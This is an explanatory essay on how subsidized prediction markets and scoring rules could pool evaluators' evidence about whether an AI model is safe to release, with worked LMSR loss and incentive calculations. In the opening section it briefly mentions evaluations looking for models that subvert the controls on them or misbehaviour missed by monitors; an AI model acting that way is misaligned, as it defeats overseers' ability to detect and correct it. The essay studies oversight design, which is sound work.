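# The Cost of Subsidized Prediction Markets for Judging AI Model Safety

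## How a subsidized market could judge whether a model is safe to release

Before a developer releases an AI model, several groups may have tested it for dangerous behaviour, each with evidence the others lack. The developer or a regulator still needs one judgement of the risk, and a prediction market is one proposed way to get it. People trade contracts whose payout depends on how a stated question turns out, and the price serves as a probability. In a subsidized market, a sponsor who wants to learn from the price agrees beforehand to lose a limited sum to the traders. The theory grew out of weather forecasting and economics. As of December 2026 there seems to be no published test of such a market on a real release decision, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

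Evidence about a model's safety is indeed scattered across organizations. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations would examine its models and safeguards (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models subvert the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce plans a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour that existing monitors may have missed, and Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings. Some of what they learn will stay private. Apollo, for instance, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally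 attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. It is also unclear whose findings should count for most, since *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the field's independence.

Suppose twelve evaluators have examined one model. An evaluator is a person, team or AI agent that tests a model and holds evidence about its safety. The developer opens trading in a contract that pays $1 if an independent panel records a severe incident of a stated kind within 12 months of release, and nothing otherwise. The incident might be that an agent running the model breaks into an outside computer system without being told to. The price opens at 10 cents because the developer's own staff estimate the risk at 10%. The numbers are made up, but most of the arguments that follow use the same contract.

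### Why a dozen experts might not trade

The $1-or-nothing contract is a common design, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). An evaluator who thinks the risk is 20% expects each contract to return 20 cents on average, and so would buy at 10 cents. A colleague who thinks the risk is 4% would sell at that price, expecting to pay out 4 cents on average. Buying raises the price, selling lowers it, and the forecast is the price at which nobody wants to trade further, as Aldridge (2026) puts it in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*.

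Most prediction markets with high trading volume use an order book, in which traders post offers to each other and no program guarantees a trade. Aldridge lists the Iowa Electronic Markets, best known for US elections, and the two largest venues today, Kalshi and Polymarket. An order book works with thousands of traders, but it may produce no trades at all in a thin market, one with few active traders or little money on offer near the current price. A market of twelve evaluators is thin.

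Part of the trouble is that traders must settle on the same contract and be willing to trade at the same time (Hanson 2003, *Combinatorial Information Market Design*). Leaving an offer open is also risky. If an evaluator offers on Monday to sell at 10 cents, and a colleague announces a serious new failure on Tuesday, someone will buy at the old price before the evaluator can withdraw the offer. Scheduled trading sessions help a little, but not when one person knows something about the question and everyone else knows they are uninformed, because then nobody takes the other side. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, add that posting an order in a thin market gives away information with little chance of benefit. They call the result a "chicken and egg" problem, in which few traders come because few are there.

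Evaluators might rationally refuse to bet with each other even when betting is easy. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a no-trade theorem. It assumes that the traders have already made every trade they want for other reasons, such as insurance, and that they agree on how to interpret new evidence. It also assumes common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable, meaning that each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Under those conditions, private information gives nobody a reason to trade. The traders are at best indifferent, and if they dislike risk they do not trade at all.

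In the paper's worked example, two people consider an even-money bet of one dollar, and there are five possible states of the evidence. Each person has narrowed the evidence down to two states and puts the odds at two to one in their own favour. If neither considers the other's reasoning, both accept. But each can work out that the other would have refused in certain states. Ruling out those states leads to further refusals, until only one state remains in which both would accept. In that state each has an even chance of winning, so anyone even slightly cautious turns the bet down. Likewise, an evaluator in the safety market who sees another expert eager to sell at 10 cents ought to wonder what that expert has found.

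The twelve evaluators might trade despite the theorem. People do bet in real markets. Hanson suggests that they are irrational or want to show off their expertise, and doubts that a new market can draw out much more of either. Evaluators also disagree about what a given test result means, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions and leaves room for some trade. Order books can work with very few people, too. Aldridge cites laboratory markets by the economist Vernon Smith in 1962 that reached near-full efficiency almost at once. However, those subjects valued the goods differently, so both sides of a trade could gain, whereas in a bet on an incident one evaluator's winnings are another's losses. The theorem therefore still means that a sponsor cannot count on differences in evidence alone to make the evaluators trade.

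### Paying one expert for an honest number

An older method, the proper scoring rule, needs no counterparty. It is a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". In 1952 Good supplied the logarithmic score, and in 1956 McCarthy became the first to state the general property clearly.

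Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give a version of Brier's rule that is easy to try out. Read in dollars, it is

payment = 100 × [1 − (r − x)²],

where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take an evaluator who believes the risk of an incident is 20%. Reporting 20% earns $36 if there is an incident and $96 if there is none, or $84 on average. Shading the report down to the developer's 10% earns $19 or $99, which averages $83. Every other report also does worse than the truth.

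The margin in that example is one dollar, so an evaluator who would rather not contradict the developer gives up only a dollar by agreeing. The sponsor can increase that margin only by scaling up all the payments. Liu and Saona raise two further difficulties. First, a forecaster who dislikes risk may prefer a safe report to a true one. Someone who believes 75% can get a certain $75 by reporting 50%, while an honest report would pay either $93.75 or $43.75. Second, a rule can make honest reporting the best strategy without paying enough to cover the research needed for an informed forecast.

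A separate problem with using twelve evaluators is that the sponsor has to combine twelve numbers. Suppose two evaluators both report 20%, up from a shared starting point of 10%. If they ran the same test, the right combined answer is 20%, but if they found independent evidence, it is 36%. Moving from 10% to 20% raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and applying that factor twice gives odds of 9:16, or 36%. Any average of the two reports is 20%, and the sponsor cannot tell from the reports alone whether the evidence was independent.

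Formal work on pooling opinions is also discouraging. Hanson cites a result about three reasonable-sounding requirements for a pooling method. First, if every expert considers two events independent, the pooled forecast should treat them as independent. Second, pooling before updating on new information should give the same result as pooling afterward. Third, pooling before dropping a variable from the problem should give the same result as pooling afterward. If a method meets any two of these requirements, its pooled forecast must equal one expert's forecast, whatever the other experts think.

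### Sharing one scoring rule

Hanson proposed that everyone use the same scoring rule, one after another. The sponsor supplies the first public report, and anyone may replace the current report at any time. At settlement, when somebody decides how the question turned out and pays everyone accordingly, each person who replaced a report receives the score of the new report minus the score of the one it replaced. Hanson called this a market scoring rule. The newcomer cannot change the old report, so subtracting its score doesn't change which new report is best, and honesty is still the best policy if it was under the plain rule.

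Suppose two of the twelve evaluators are a red team, which attacks the model to provoke bad behaviour, and an interpretability team, which studies its internal workings. The red team finds something worrying and moves the report from 10% to 20%. The interpretability team sees this, has independent evidence of the same problem, and moves it to 36%. Under the $100 rule above, their payoffs are as follows.

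| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Red team, 10% to 20% | +$17.00 | −$3.00 |
| Interpretability team, 20% to 36% | +$23.04 | −$8.96 |
| Sponsor | −$40.04 | +$11.96 |

Each team deposits its possible loss before it moves the report, so no team can avoid paying if it turns out to be wrong. The amount the sponsor owes depends only on the first and last reports. The 20% report in the middle cancels out because each trader in effect pays off the one before, as *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) also explains. If ten teams had taken thirty steps to get from 10% to 36%, the sponsor would owe the same $40.04. This is why Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, could write that groups cost no more than individuals. By contrast, twelve separate scoring rules would require twelve payments.

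If the interpretability team's evidence is instead reassuring, the team moves the report from 20% back to 10%. It then wins $3 if there is no incident and loses $17 if there is one. These are the red team's payoffs with the signs reversed, so the two teams have in effect bet against each other, and the sponsor owes nothing.

Traders don't need to think about scores. The red team's position, in which it gains $17 or loses $3, is the same as buying 20 contracts for $3 in total, an average of 15 cents each, as the price rises from 10 to 20 cents. A sponsor can therefore offer the same payoffs through an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, trades with anyone and moves the price after each trade. The subsidy is the money the sponsor loses through this program. The sponsor can calculate its largest possible loss before anyone trades, because it chooses the opening report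 and no report can score better than certainty in the right answer. Hanson favoured a version based on the logarithmic score, called the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which uses different formulas but pays for improvements in the same way.

The subsidy also deals with the no-trade argument. The market maker has no secret evidence, and everyone knows that its sponsor is prepared to lose money, so its willingness to take the other side of a bet is no warning that the bet is bad. As Chen and Pennock point out, if the market maker expects to lose on average, the traders as a group expect to gain, so a rational person can join in. Even a single trader can move the price.

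The claim about honesty assumes a trader who considers only the trade at hand, which *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) calls a "myopic" trader. But the red team will probably get another turn, so it might do better by waiting to trade until the interpretability team has traded, or by first pushing the price the wrong way and profiting later from correcting it.

### From one trader to many

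In 2003, Hanson made the case for market scoring rules as a remedy for thin markets, using a chart that plots accuracy against the number of estimates per trader. Ordinary markets do well when many traders work on each question, but stop functioning as the number of traders per question falls towards one. Scoring rules still work with a single person but run into the pooling problem when there are many. A market scoring rule should match the better method at each end, because it is a scoring rule when it has one user and a market maker when many people trade through it.

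The chart is a sketch, and the argument is strongest at its two ends. Twelve evaluators fall between them, where the result depends on how well each evaluator infers what the others know. The interpretability team could reach 36% only because it understood that the red team's evidence was independent of its own. If it had taken the 20% as a summary of everything known, including its own findings, it would not have changed the price. Hanson concedes that people exchanging opinions in conversation do not converge as the theory of rational agents predicts, and bases his case on the track record of betting markets instead. Most of those markets had far more than twelve participants, so the case for small groups needs separate evidence.

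Paying a market maker is easier to justify for a market on model safety than for a public exchange. Polymarket started with an automated market maker and moved to an order book. Aldridge reads this as a general pattern in which the subsidy is worth its cost while counterparties are scarce and becomes unnecessary once enough traders arrive. A safety question that depends on confidential access to an unreleased model may never attract enough traders to make the subsidy unnecessary.

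Whether such a market is worth running before a release depends on its cost, whether evaluators reveal what they know, and whether anyone can settle the contract. The theory is most definite about cost. It is much less definite about whether evaluators will reveal what they know, because an employer, a reputation or a working relationship with the developer may matter more to them than a few dollars of expected profit. Hanson assumed that somebody could verify the outcome later "with little controversy". *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) treats the same requirement as an obstacle, because a conventional prediction market cannot distribute gains and losses among experts until someone knows the truth. Settling the contract in the example takes a panel, a workable definition of "severe" and a 12-month wait after release. If a high price persuades the developer not to release the model,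 the 12 months never begin and the contract cannot be settled this way.

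## What the sponsor can lose

Before an LMSR market opens, the sponsor chooses an opening price and the liquidity parameter b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. Those two choices fix the sponsor's largest possible loss. The usual figure for that loss, b times the logarithm of the number of outcomes, holds only when every outcome opens at the same price. A contract on a rare and severe incident would open at unequal prices.

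### From contracts to losses

The market maker counts the contracts that traders hold on each outcome. If q_i is the count for outcome i, the cost function is

C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(q_i / b)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all outcomes. A trader who changes the counts from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q), or receives money if the difference is negative. The price of a very small purchase on outcome i is

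p_i = exp(q_i / b) / Σ exp(q_j / b).

These prices always add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The sponsor can open the market at unequal prices by starting the counts at unequal numbers, as if somebody already held some contracts.

If b is $10,000 and the incident contract opens at 10 cents, the red team buys 8,109 contracts to move the price to 20 cents. It pays $1,178, or about 14.5 cents each. The interpretability team then moves the price to 36 cents. Its evidence also multiplies the odds by 2.25, so it buys the same number of contracts, but it pays $2,231. If there is an incident, the sponsor owes $16,219 on contracts it sold for $3,409, a loss of $12,809 after rounding. If there is no incident, it keeps the $3,409.

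There is a shortcut to the same number. When outcome i happens, the sponsor's loss is what it pays out minus what it took in:

(q_i − q_i⁰) − [C(q) − C(q⁰)],

where q⁰ holds the opening counts. Taking logarithms in the price formula gives b ln p_i = q_i − C(q). Substituting that, as Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026), in *LOPMM*, do, leaves

loss = b ln(final price of the true outcome / opening price of the true outcome).

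In the example, this is $10,000 × ln(36/10), which is again $12,809. A negative result means the sponsor made money because the traders moved the price the wrong way.

No final price can exceed 1, so the loss can never exceed b ln(1/opening price). If all n outcomes open at 1/n, the bound is b ln n. Otherwise, it is b ln(1/lowest opening price). A developer who budgets b ln 2 for the incident contract because it has two outcomes sets aside $6,931 for a possible loss of $23,026.

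### Why a low opening price is cheap on average

| Opening price | Most the sponsor can lose if there is an incident | Most it can lose if there is none | Average of the two, weighted by the opening price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $6,931 | $6,931 | $6,931 |
| 10% | $23,026 | $1,054 | $3,251 |
| 1% | $46,052 | $101 | $560 |

The last column is b times the entropy of the opening prices, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at even odds and zero at certainty. Hanson derives it as the largest loss a sponsor should expect if the opening prices are the sponsor's honest estimate and the traders end up certain of the truth.

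A lower opening price reduces the sponsor's average loss but raises its worst-case loss. When a market opens at 1%, usually no incident happens and the traders have almost nothing to correct. But when an incident does happen, the market maker has sold a great many contracts for a few cents each that now pay a dollar. If traders raise the price from 1% to just 10%, the sponsor already loses $23,026 if the incident happens, half of the $46,052 worst case, even though the traders still think the incident unlikely. A large loss therefore doesn't require anyone to be certain of an incident in advance, and the sponsor needs the full $46,052 in reserve until settlement, even though it will probably spend very little of it.

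The sponsor could avoid the tail by opening the market at 50%, but the developer would then be paying for something its staff had already told it. The first evaluator to arrive would move the market to the developer's own 10% estimate and expect to earn $3,681, more than half of the expected maximum loss of $6,931. Opening too low is also wasteful. If the risk is really 10%, opening at 1% instead of 10% raises the expected maximum loss from $3,251 to $4,696.

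These averages are upper limits because real evaluators will stop short of certainty. For a market that has closed, Moshrefi and colleagues show that the average loss, using the closing prices as the probabilities, is b times the relative entropy between closing and opening prices. By that measure, a move from 10% to 36% produces an average loss of $2,429. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (Agrawal, Delage and colleagues, 2009) reaches a similar interpretation by treating the market maker as minimizing risk. In that framework, the LMSR's implied attitude to risk describes how much the sponsor will invest to learn that the truth is far from its prior belief.

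A sponsor with a fixed budget can reverse the calculation to find the largest b it can afford, which is smaller for rarer harms. If it can lose at most $10,000, it can set b at $14,427 for a market opening at 50%, but only $4,343 at 10% and $2,171 at 1%.

### How much liquidity a budget buys

When b is small, a modest trade moves the price a long way. Chen and Pennock measure this by instantaneous liquidity, the number of contracts per unit of price change at the current price p. For a two-outcome LMSR it is b/[p(1 − p)], which is lowest at even odds. With b = $10,000, it takes about 40 contracts to move the price from 50 cents to 50.1, and about 960 to move it from 1 cent to 1.1.

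They also show that the sponsor's largest loss, starting from equal prices, is the area between the price curve and the line at $1 as traders buy only one outcome. A flatter curve means more liquidity, but it also takes more buying to reach $1, which adds area. So if two symmetric market makers have the same worst-case loss, one that offers more liquidity at some prices must offer less at others.

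With the alternative based on logarithmic utility and the same $6,931 loss limit from even odds, it takes only about 28 contracts to move the price from 50 cents to 50.1, but about 3,300 to move it from 1 cent to 1.1. That looks attractive for rare harms, where the price will usually be near zero, but if the market opens at 1%, the sponsor could lose up to $68,967, compared with $46,052 for the LMSR.

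Chen and Pennock also find the cheapest way to guarantee a minimum liquidity at every price. With two outcomes, the sponsor must risk at least one-eighth of that minimum, in dollars. The LMSR in the example always provides at least 40,000 contracts per dollar of price change. Guaranteeing that much liquidity requires risking at least $5,000, and the LMSR's sponsor risks $6,931, about 39% more.

The quadratic rule reaches the floor. Its price rises linearly as traders buy, and if all n outcomes start at equal prices, the sponsor can lose at most b(n − 1)/n, which is below b for any number of outcomes. In a two-outcome market with b = $10,000, the bound is $16,200 if the price opens at 10% and $19,602 if it opens at 1%, and it stays below $20,000 however low the opening price. The weakness is that the rule gives traders little reward for distinguishing between small risks. An evaluator who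 correctly lowers the price from 1% to 0.1% earns about $2 if there is no incident, whereas the LMSR would pay about $90. If the release decision depends on whether the chance of a catastrophic failure is 1% or 0.1%, the quadratic rule costs the sponsor little because it pays traders very little for that information.

### Changing the liquidity while the market runs

With a fixed b, the sponsor has to guess in advance how much trading there will be. Simply raising b later breaks the original budget. Suppose the sponsor doubles b to $20,000 after the price reaches 36%, without changing the price. The sponsor can then lose $12,809 from before the change and $20,433 from after it, for a total of $33,242 instead of the original $23,026.

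Earlier liquidity-sensitive designs tie depth to trading activity. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2014 design in which liquidity grows with the total volume traded. This suits a market that attracts more money over time, but the design cannot reduce liquidity, even if trading declines sharply or the market maker accumulates a dangerous position.

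Their own design combines several cost functions with different liquidity levels into one price. After each trade, a learning algorithm adjusts their weights, giving more to deep markets when trades are moving the price too much and more to shallow ones when the sponsor's exposure is growing. Changing the weights could give traders a risk-free profit, so the market maker adds a fee equal to the largest possible drop in the combined cost function. If the opening prices are equal, this keeps the sponsor's loss below the deepest component's worst-case loss plus (ln M)/β, where M is the number of components and β controls how they mix. With components at b = $5,000, $10,000 and $20,000, a sponsor opening at even odds would need to budget $13,863 for the $20,000 component's worst-case loss, plus the extra term.

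The fees can make small trades unprofitable even when the trader is right, which is a drawback if evaluators have only slight corrections to offer. So far the evidence for this design is mathematical proof and simulation. The learning guarantee also concerns performance over many trades. A dozen evaluators might make fifty trades in total, which probably isn't enough for an algorithm to learn much about the liquidity they need.

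Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026), in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, study at which prices the sponsor loses its money. They compare the rate of loss with the value of the market maker's remaining holdings, which for a two-outcome LMSR is b times the entropy of the current price. The last column of the table gives this value ($6,931, $3,251 and $560), which is also the sponsor's expected remaining loss whenever the price is at that level. Their uniform design makes the rate of loss the same fraction of this value at every price, and it has the smallest worst-case fraction of all the designs they consider.

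How uneven the LMSR is by this standard depends on how news arrives. If evidence shifts the log odds in steady increments, their formula implies that at a price of 1% the LMSR loses money at about half the relative rate it does at 50%. A uniform design would remove that difference, and the sponsor could then schedule its losses by adding or withdrawing liquidity, for example to spend more of the subsidy before the release decision.

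To build it, however, the sponsor has to assume in advance how the price will move. The theory covers questions with two outcomes and prices that move continuously, and Moallemi and colleagues leave fitting it to real price data for later work. Safety evidence often arrives in jumps, as when a red team finds a working attack and the estimate doubles that afternoon. They also accept that a sponsor may want to pay more for information at some prices than at others. A developer that would cancel the release if the price rose above 5% has good reason to concentrate its money around 5%, so uniformity may be the wrong goal for it. For a first safety market, an ordinary LMSR with a well-chosen opening price seems easier to defend.

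### Several harms and several models

A developer usually has several questions. For example, asking about five kinds of harm in each of three models makes fifteen yes-or-no questions, with 32,768 possible combinations of answers. As sponsor, it could run fifteen separate LMSR markets or a single one covering every combination. If every question opens at even odds, the maximum loss is the same either way, 15 × b ln 2, or $103,972 with b = $10,000. If each question instead opens at 10% and the sponsor treats the questions as independent, the expected maximum loss is $48,762 and the worst case is $345,388.

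The joint market becomes cheaper when the questions are related. Hanson argues that the entropy of a joint distribution never exceeds the sum of the entropies of its parts. Suppose two models share most of their training, and the sponsor puts the chance of an incident at 10% for each and at 5% for both. With two separate markets, the sponsor's expected maximum loss is $6,502 and its worst-case loss is $46,052. One joint market lowers these to $5,875 and $29,957, because the opening prices already reflect the connection and the sponsor doesn't pay traders to point it out.

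Traders in a joint market can also bet on conditional questions, such as whether the second model will fail if the first one does. Under the LMSR, such a bet leaves the price of the first failure unchanged, and Hanson notes that only the logarithmic rule has this property. An evaluator who understands how failures spread between models can therefore contribute without estimating how likely the first failure is.

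Computing the prices is the harder part. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) that exact LMSR pricing over combinations is #P-hard, even when traders may make only very simple bets. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle whose individual solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast general method. The result concerns how the work grows with the number of questions, so it matters much less for a small set. Fifteen yes-or-no questions have 32,768 combinations, which a computer can list. In 2003, Hanson put the practical limit of listing at around thirty such questions.

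Running an independent market for each combination of questions can cost the sponsor far more than running one joint market, because the sponsor pays for the same information again in every market it affects. Five harms have 31 possible groupings, from single harms up to all five together. If each grouping has its own LMSR over all its possible answers and starts at even odds, the combined bound on the sponsor's loss is $554,518, compared with $34,657 for one joint market.

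Moshrefi and colleagues measured that waste using recorded Kalshi bets on 83 professional basketball games. The bets were parlays, which pay only if several events all happen. When the trades were replayed with b = 10, independent markets lost $174,050 more than it would have cost to run the single-event markets alone. The researchers' design, which uses the single-event positions to price each combination, earned $31 and did better in 64 of the 83 games.

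The replay took the historical trades as given, although people facing different prices would have traded differently. The design's mathematical guarantees also require informed traders who report honestly. According to the paper, a strategic trader might find a loop of individually valid trades that extracts money repeatedly, a problem it leaves unsolved. A sponsor with fifteen questions can avoid this risk by computing the exact joint market.

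### When the bound fails

All these limits depend on the market maker charging exactly what the cost function requires, and approximate prices can break them. *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2012) gives the example of Predictalot, Yahoo's play-money market on the 2⁶³ possible outcomes of a basketball tournament. Predictalot estimated its prices by random sampling, so it could quote two different prices for the same request with no trade in between, and a trader could profit from the difference. Hanson describes the general danger as becoming a "money pump". Abernethy and colleagues offer a safer approximation, in which the market maker is designed around the limited list of contracts on offer and the logical constraints between prices are loosened while still bounding the loss.

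The bound also depends on traders making deposits before they trade. Without deposits, a trader could keep any winnings but default on losses, which Hanson calls "heads I win, tails I'm bankrupt". Adding outcomes during trading can also raise the sponsor's maximum loss, because the final report can then be more informative than the original budget allowed for. A developer that splits "severe incident" into three types halfway through would need to recalculate the bound.

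A less obvious failure comes from trying to protect traders' privacy. An evaluator who works for the developer may not want management to see a bet that the model is dangerous, and in an ordinary LMSR market anyone watching the prices can work out every trade. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan, 2016) studies market makers that hide trades by adding random noise to the contract counts before quoting a price. The privacy standard is differential privacy, which in its basic form means that changing any one trade may change the probability of any published sequence of prices by at most a factor of e^ε, so a small ε means strong protection.

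They proved that such a market maker cannot combine a bounded expected loss with lasting privacy. A trader who believes the right price is 20 cents will buy whenever the noise pushes the price below 20 and sell whenever it pushes the price above 20. If the trader is right, each of these trades is profitable on average. To keep hiding trades, the market maker has to keep adding noise, so it keeps paying traders to correct its own errors. To stop its losses from growing without limit, it has to let the privacy weaken so that e^ε grows faster than the number of trades. The proof covers noise that doesn't depend on the current trade, which includes the standard methods.

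In *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets*, Frongillo and Waggoner (2017) limit the sponsor's loss by adding a fee to every trade, set high enough to cancel the expected profit from betting against the noise. Traders pay before the market maker draws the next piece of noise, so they can't wait to see whether it favours them. With the fee, the bound on the sponsor's loss grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of participants. To remove that growth, they divide the market into stages, each for four times as many participants as the last. Every completed stage collects enough in fees to cover the possible loss in the next, so the total bound no longer depends on the number of participants.

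The repair works in theory, but it suits markets with many traders. Suppose each person may trade one $1 contract at a time, and the sponsor wants ε = 1 and 95% confidence that published prices are within 5 cents of the true ones. Under the formula that Frongillo and Waggoner use to set the market's sensitivity, twelve evaluators who all bought a contract would together move the true price by less than half a cent. The fee would be 5 cents, so at an opening price of 10 cents, nobody who put the risk between 5% and 15% would expect to profit. For the staged version, the same settings limit the sponsor's loss to roughly $90,000 on an LMSR that opens at even odds.

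Cummings and colleagues also designed a private bet without a running price. Each person submits a probability and a stake once, and randomized payments hide the reports. The operator only redistributes the stakes, so there is no subsidy and the no-trade argument applies again. With a dozen evaluators, the sponsor would probably do better to have a trusted outsider run an ordinary LMSR market and hide the traders' names. The traders' colleagues might still guess who made a large trade, but the sponsor's loss would still be bounded.

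## What the subsidy buys in information and effort

What the sponsor loses, the traders win, so the formula for the sponsor's loss also tells an evaluator what to expect from a trade. Suppose the price is p and an evaluator's evidence justifies a probability of q. According to Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, moving an LMSR price from p to q earns an expected profit of

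b × D(q‖p), where D(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The relative entropy D(q‖p) measures how far the evidence has moved the probability from p to q. It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so an evaluator expects a profit exactly when their evidence changes the probability. The parameter b is the price per unit of this information.

At this subsidy, the red team earns little for finding evidence of rare harms. With b = $10,000, it expects to earn $444 for moving the price from 10% to 20%, $39 for moving it from 1% to 2%, and about $4 for moving it from 0.1% to 0.2%. The reward shrinks because doubling a small probability still leaves an incident very unlikely.

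### Paying for one test

Those sums reward evidence that an evaluator already has. If the evaluator still has to gather it, b must be much larger. Suppose the red team is considering a test that costs $20,000 in staff time and computing. The test catches 60% of dangerous models, meaning those that would cause an incident within 12 months, and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Suppose also that someone can settle the contract even if the developer cancels the release, which is a separate problem.

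The market opens at a 10% probability that the model is dangerous. Out of 1,000 models with that risk, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 60 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 40% chance of being dangerous (60 out of 150), and an unflagged model has a 4.7% chance (40 out of 850). The information gain is 0.311 if the test flags the model and 0.019 if it doesn't. The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 0.063.

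For the red team to expect $20,000 from trading, b must be about $318,000. The sponsor's worst case is then near $733,000, although it expects to pay only $20,000 if the red team is the only trader. The red team's position looks like this:

| Test result and outcome | Chance | Trading profit | Profit after paying for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, incident | 6% | +$441,000 | +$421,000 |
| Alarm, no incident | 9% | −$129,000 | −$149,000 |
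| No alarm, no incident | 81% | +$18,000 | −$2,000 |
| No alarm, incident | 4% | −$240,000 | −$260,000 |

The red team's average profit is zero, as intended, but it makes a profit only 6% of the time. By far the most common result is that it tests competently, forecasts correctly and takes a small loss. So $318,000 is a minimum, and a real evaluator would probably want considerably more.

The payoffs discourage a red team from faking test results, but they deter a fake alarm much more than a fake pass. A team that skipped the test and traded as if it had raised an alarm would expect to lose about $72,000. If it instead traded as if the model had passed, it would expect to lose only about $7,600, and it would win $18,000 nine times out of ten. A sponsor worried about rubber-stamping shouldn't rely on the market alone to prevent it.

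The sponsor has to risk more money when the harm is rarer. If the market opens at 1%, the same test gives an information gain of only 0.0074, so b has to be about $2.7 million and the worst-case loss is about $12.5 million. The expected payment is still $20,000, but few sponsors would want to reserve $12.5 million to buy a $20,000 test.

A fixed fee avoids this problem. If the developer knows which test it wants and can check that somebody ran it properly, it can pay $20,000. The market has an advantage when the sponsor doesn't know who might find something, or how good their tests are.

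Some scoring rules are designed to motivate effort at less risk to the sponsor. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) describes a 2020 result by Hartline and colleagues for a forecaster who must decide whether to pay for information from a test. If payments must stay within a fixed range and the sponsor knows how informative the test is, a V-shaped rule gives the strongest incentive. Under this rule, an honest forecaster's expected payment is lowest at the starting estimate and rises in a straight line on either side.

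In the example, this means the red team may buy or sell a fixed 222,222 contracts at the opening price of 10 cents each. Its expected profit is again $20,000, but the sponsor can now lose at most $200,000. But an evaluator who believes the risk is 11% places the same bet as one who believes it is 40%, so the sponsor learns only whether the evaluator thinks the risk is above or below 10%. The sponsor would also need to see the test result.

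The V-shaped rule also depends on knowing the test's quality in advance. Wang and Yu report later work from 2021 on sponsors who face several possible kinds of evidence, in which the logarithmic rule did well in simulations. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the LMSR in a market open to twelve evaluators with different methods.

### What the answer is worth to the developer

Suppose releasing the model brings the developer $20 million and an incident costs it $100 million. Release is worthwhile if the risk of an incident is below 20%. Without the test, the developer releases at a 10% risk and expects to make $10 million. With the test, it releases only if there is no alarm. This happens 85% of the time, and those releases make $15.3 million on average, so the developer expects to make $13 million overall and the test is worth about $3 million.

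In theory, the subsidy is small compared with the stakes. The expected payment for the test is less than 1% of its value. If other traders then established the truth with certainty, the sponsor would expect to lose about $103,000 in total. Even the worst-case loss of $733,000 is about a quarter of $3 million.

The test has this value only because an alarm changes the developer's decision. If release brought in $50 million, the developer would cancel the release only at a probability above 50%. It would release the model even after an alarm, so the test would be worth nothing to it. The market would still pay the red team $20,000 on average.

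Wang and Yu show that any decision can be rewritten as a proper scoring rule whose expected payment equals the decision-maker's expected benefit. For the release decision, this is another V-shaped rule, with its turning point at the 20% cut-off. It pays nothing for evidence that moves the estimate from 5% to 15%, whereas the LMSR pays for movement anywhere. An LMSR sponsor may therefore spend most of the subsidy on refining an estimate that is too low to stop the release.

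The test's value also depends on who bears the damage. If the developer would pay only $30 million of the $100 million, it would still expect to gain $8 million by releasing after an alarm. The test is then worth nothing to the developer but still $3 million to a regulator that counts all the costs. This seems a good reason for someone other than the developer to provide at least part of the subsidy.

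### Paying once for shared evidence

The sponsor could instead pay each evaluator under a separate scoring rule. Suppose two evaluators each run a test of the quality described above, and b is $318,000 in every case. The expected payments depend on how much their evidence overlaps.

| | Both run the same test and get the same result | They run independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate scoring rules | $40,000 | $40,000 |
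| One shared market | $20,000 | $35,800 |

When several evaluators have the same evidence, the sponsor of a market pays for it once, but a sponsor who uses a separate scoring rule for each evaluator pays for it every time. Separate rules also reward copying, whereas copying the current price in a market earns nothing. Under separate rules, an evaluator who sees a colleague's report can submit the same number and collect the same payment without running any tests, so the sponsor has to keep the reports secret.

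The saving is much smaller when the tests are independent. The second evaluator to trade expects to earn only about $15,800, less than the $20,000 cost of a test, because the first test has already revealed part of the answer. For both evaluators to expect to cover their costs, the sponsor would have to raise b to about $403,000. It would then expect to pay $45,400, more than the separate rules cost, because the larger b overpays the first evaluator. So the market is cheaper when evaluators have the same information, but not necessarily when the sponsor wants several independent tests.

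After an alarm, when the price is 40%, a further independent test is worth about $46,700 to the evaluator who runs it, compared with about $10,300 after a reassuring result. Evaluators therefore have reason to follow up on alarms but little reason to double-check reassuring results.

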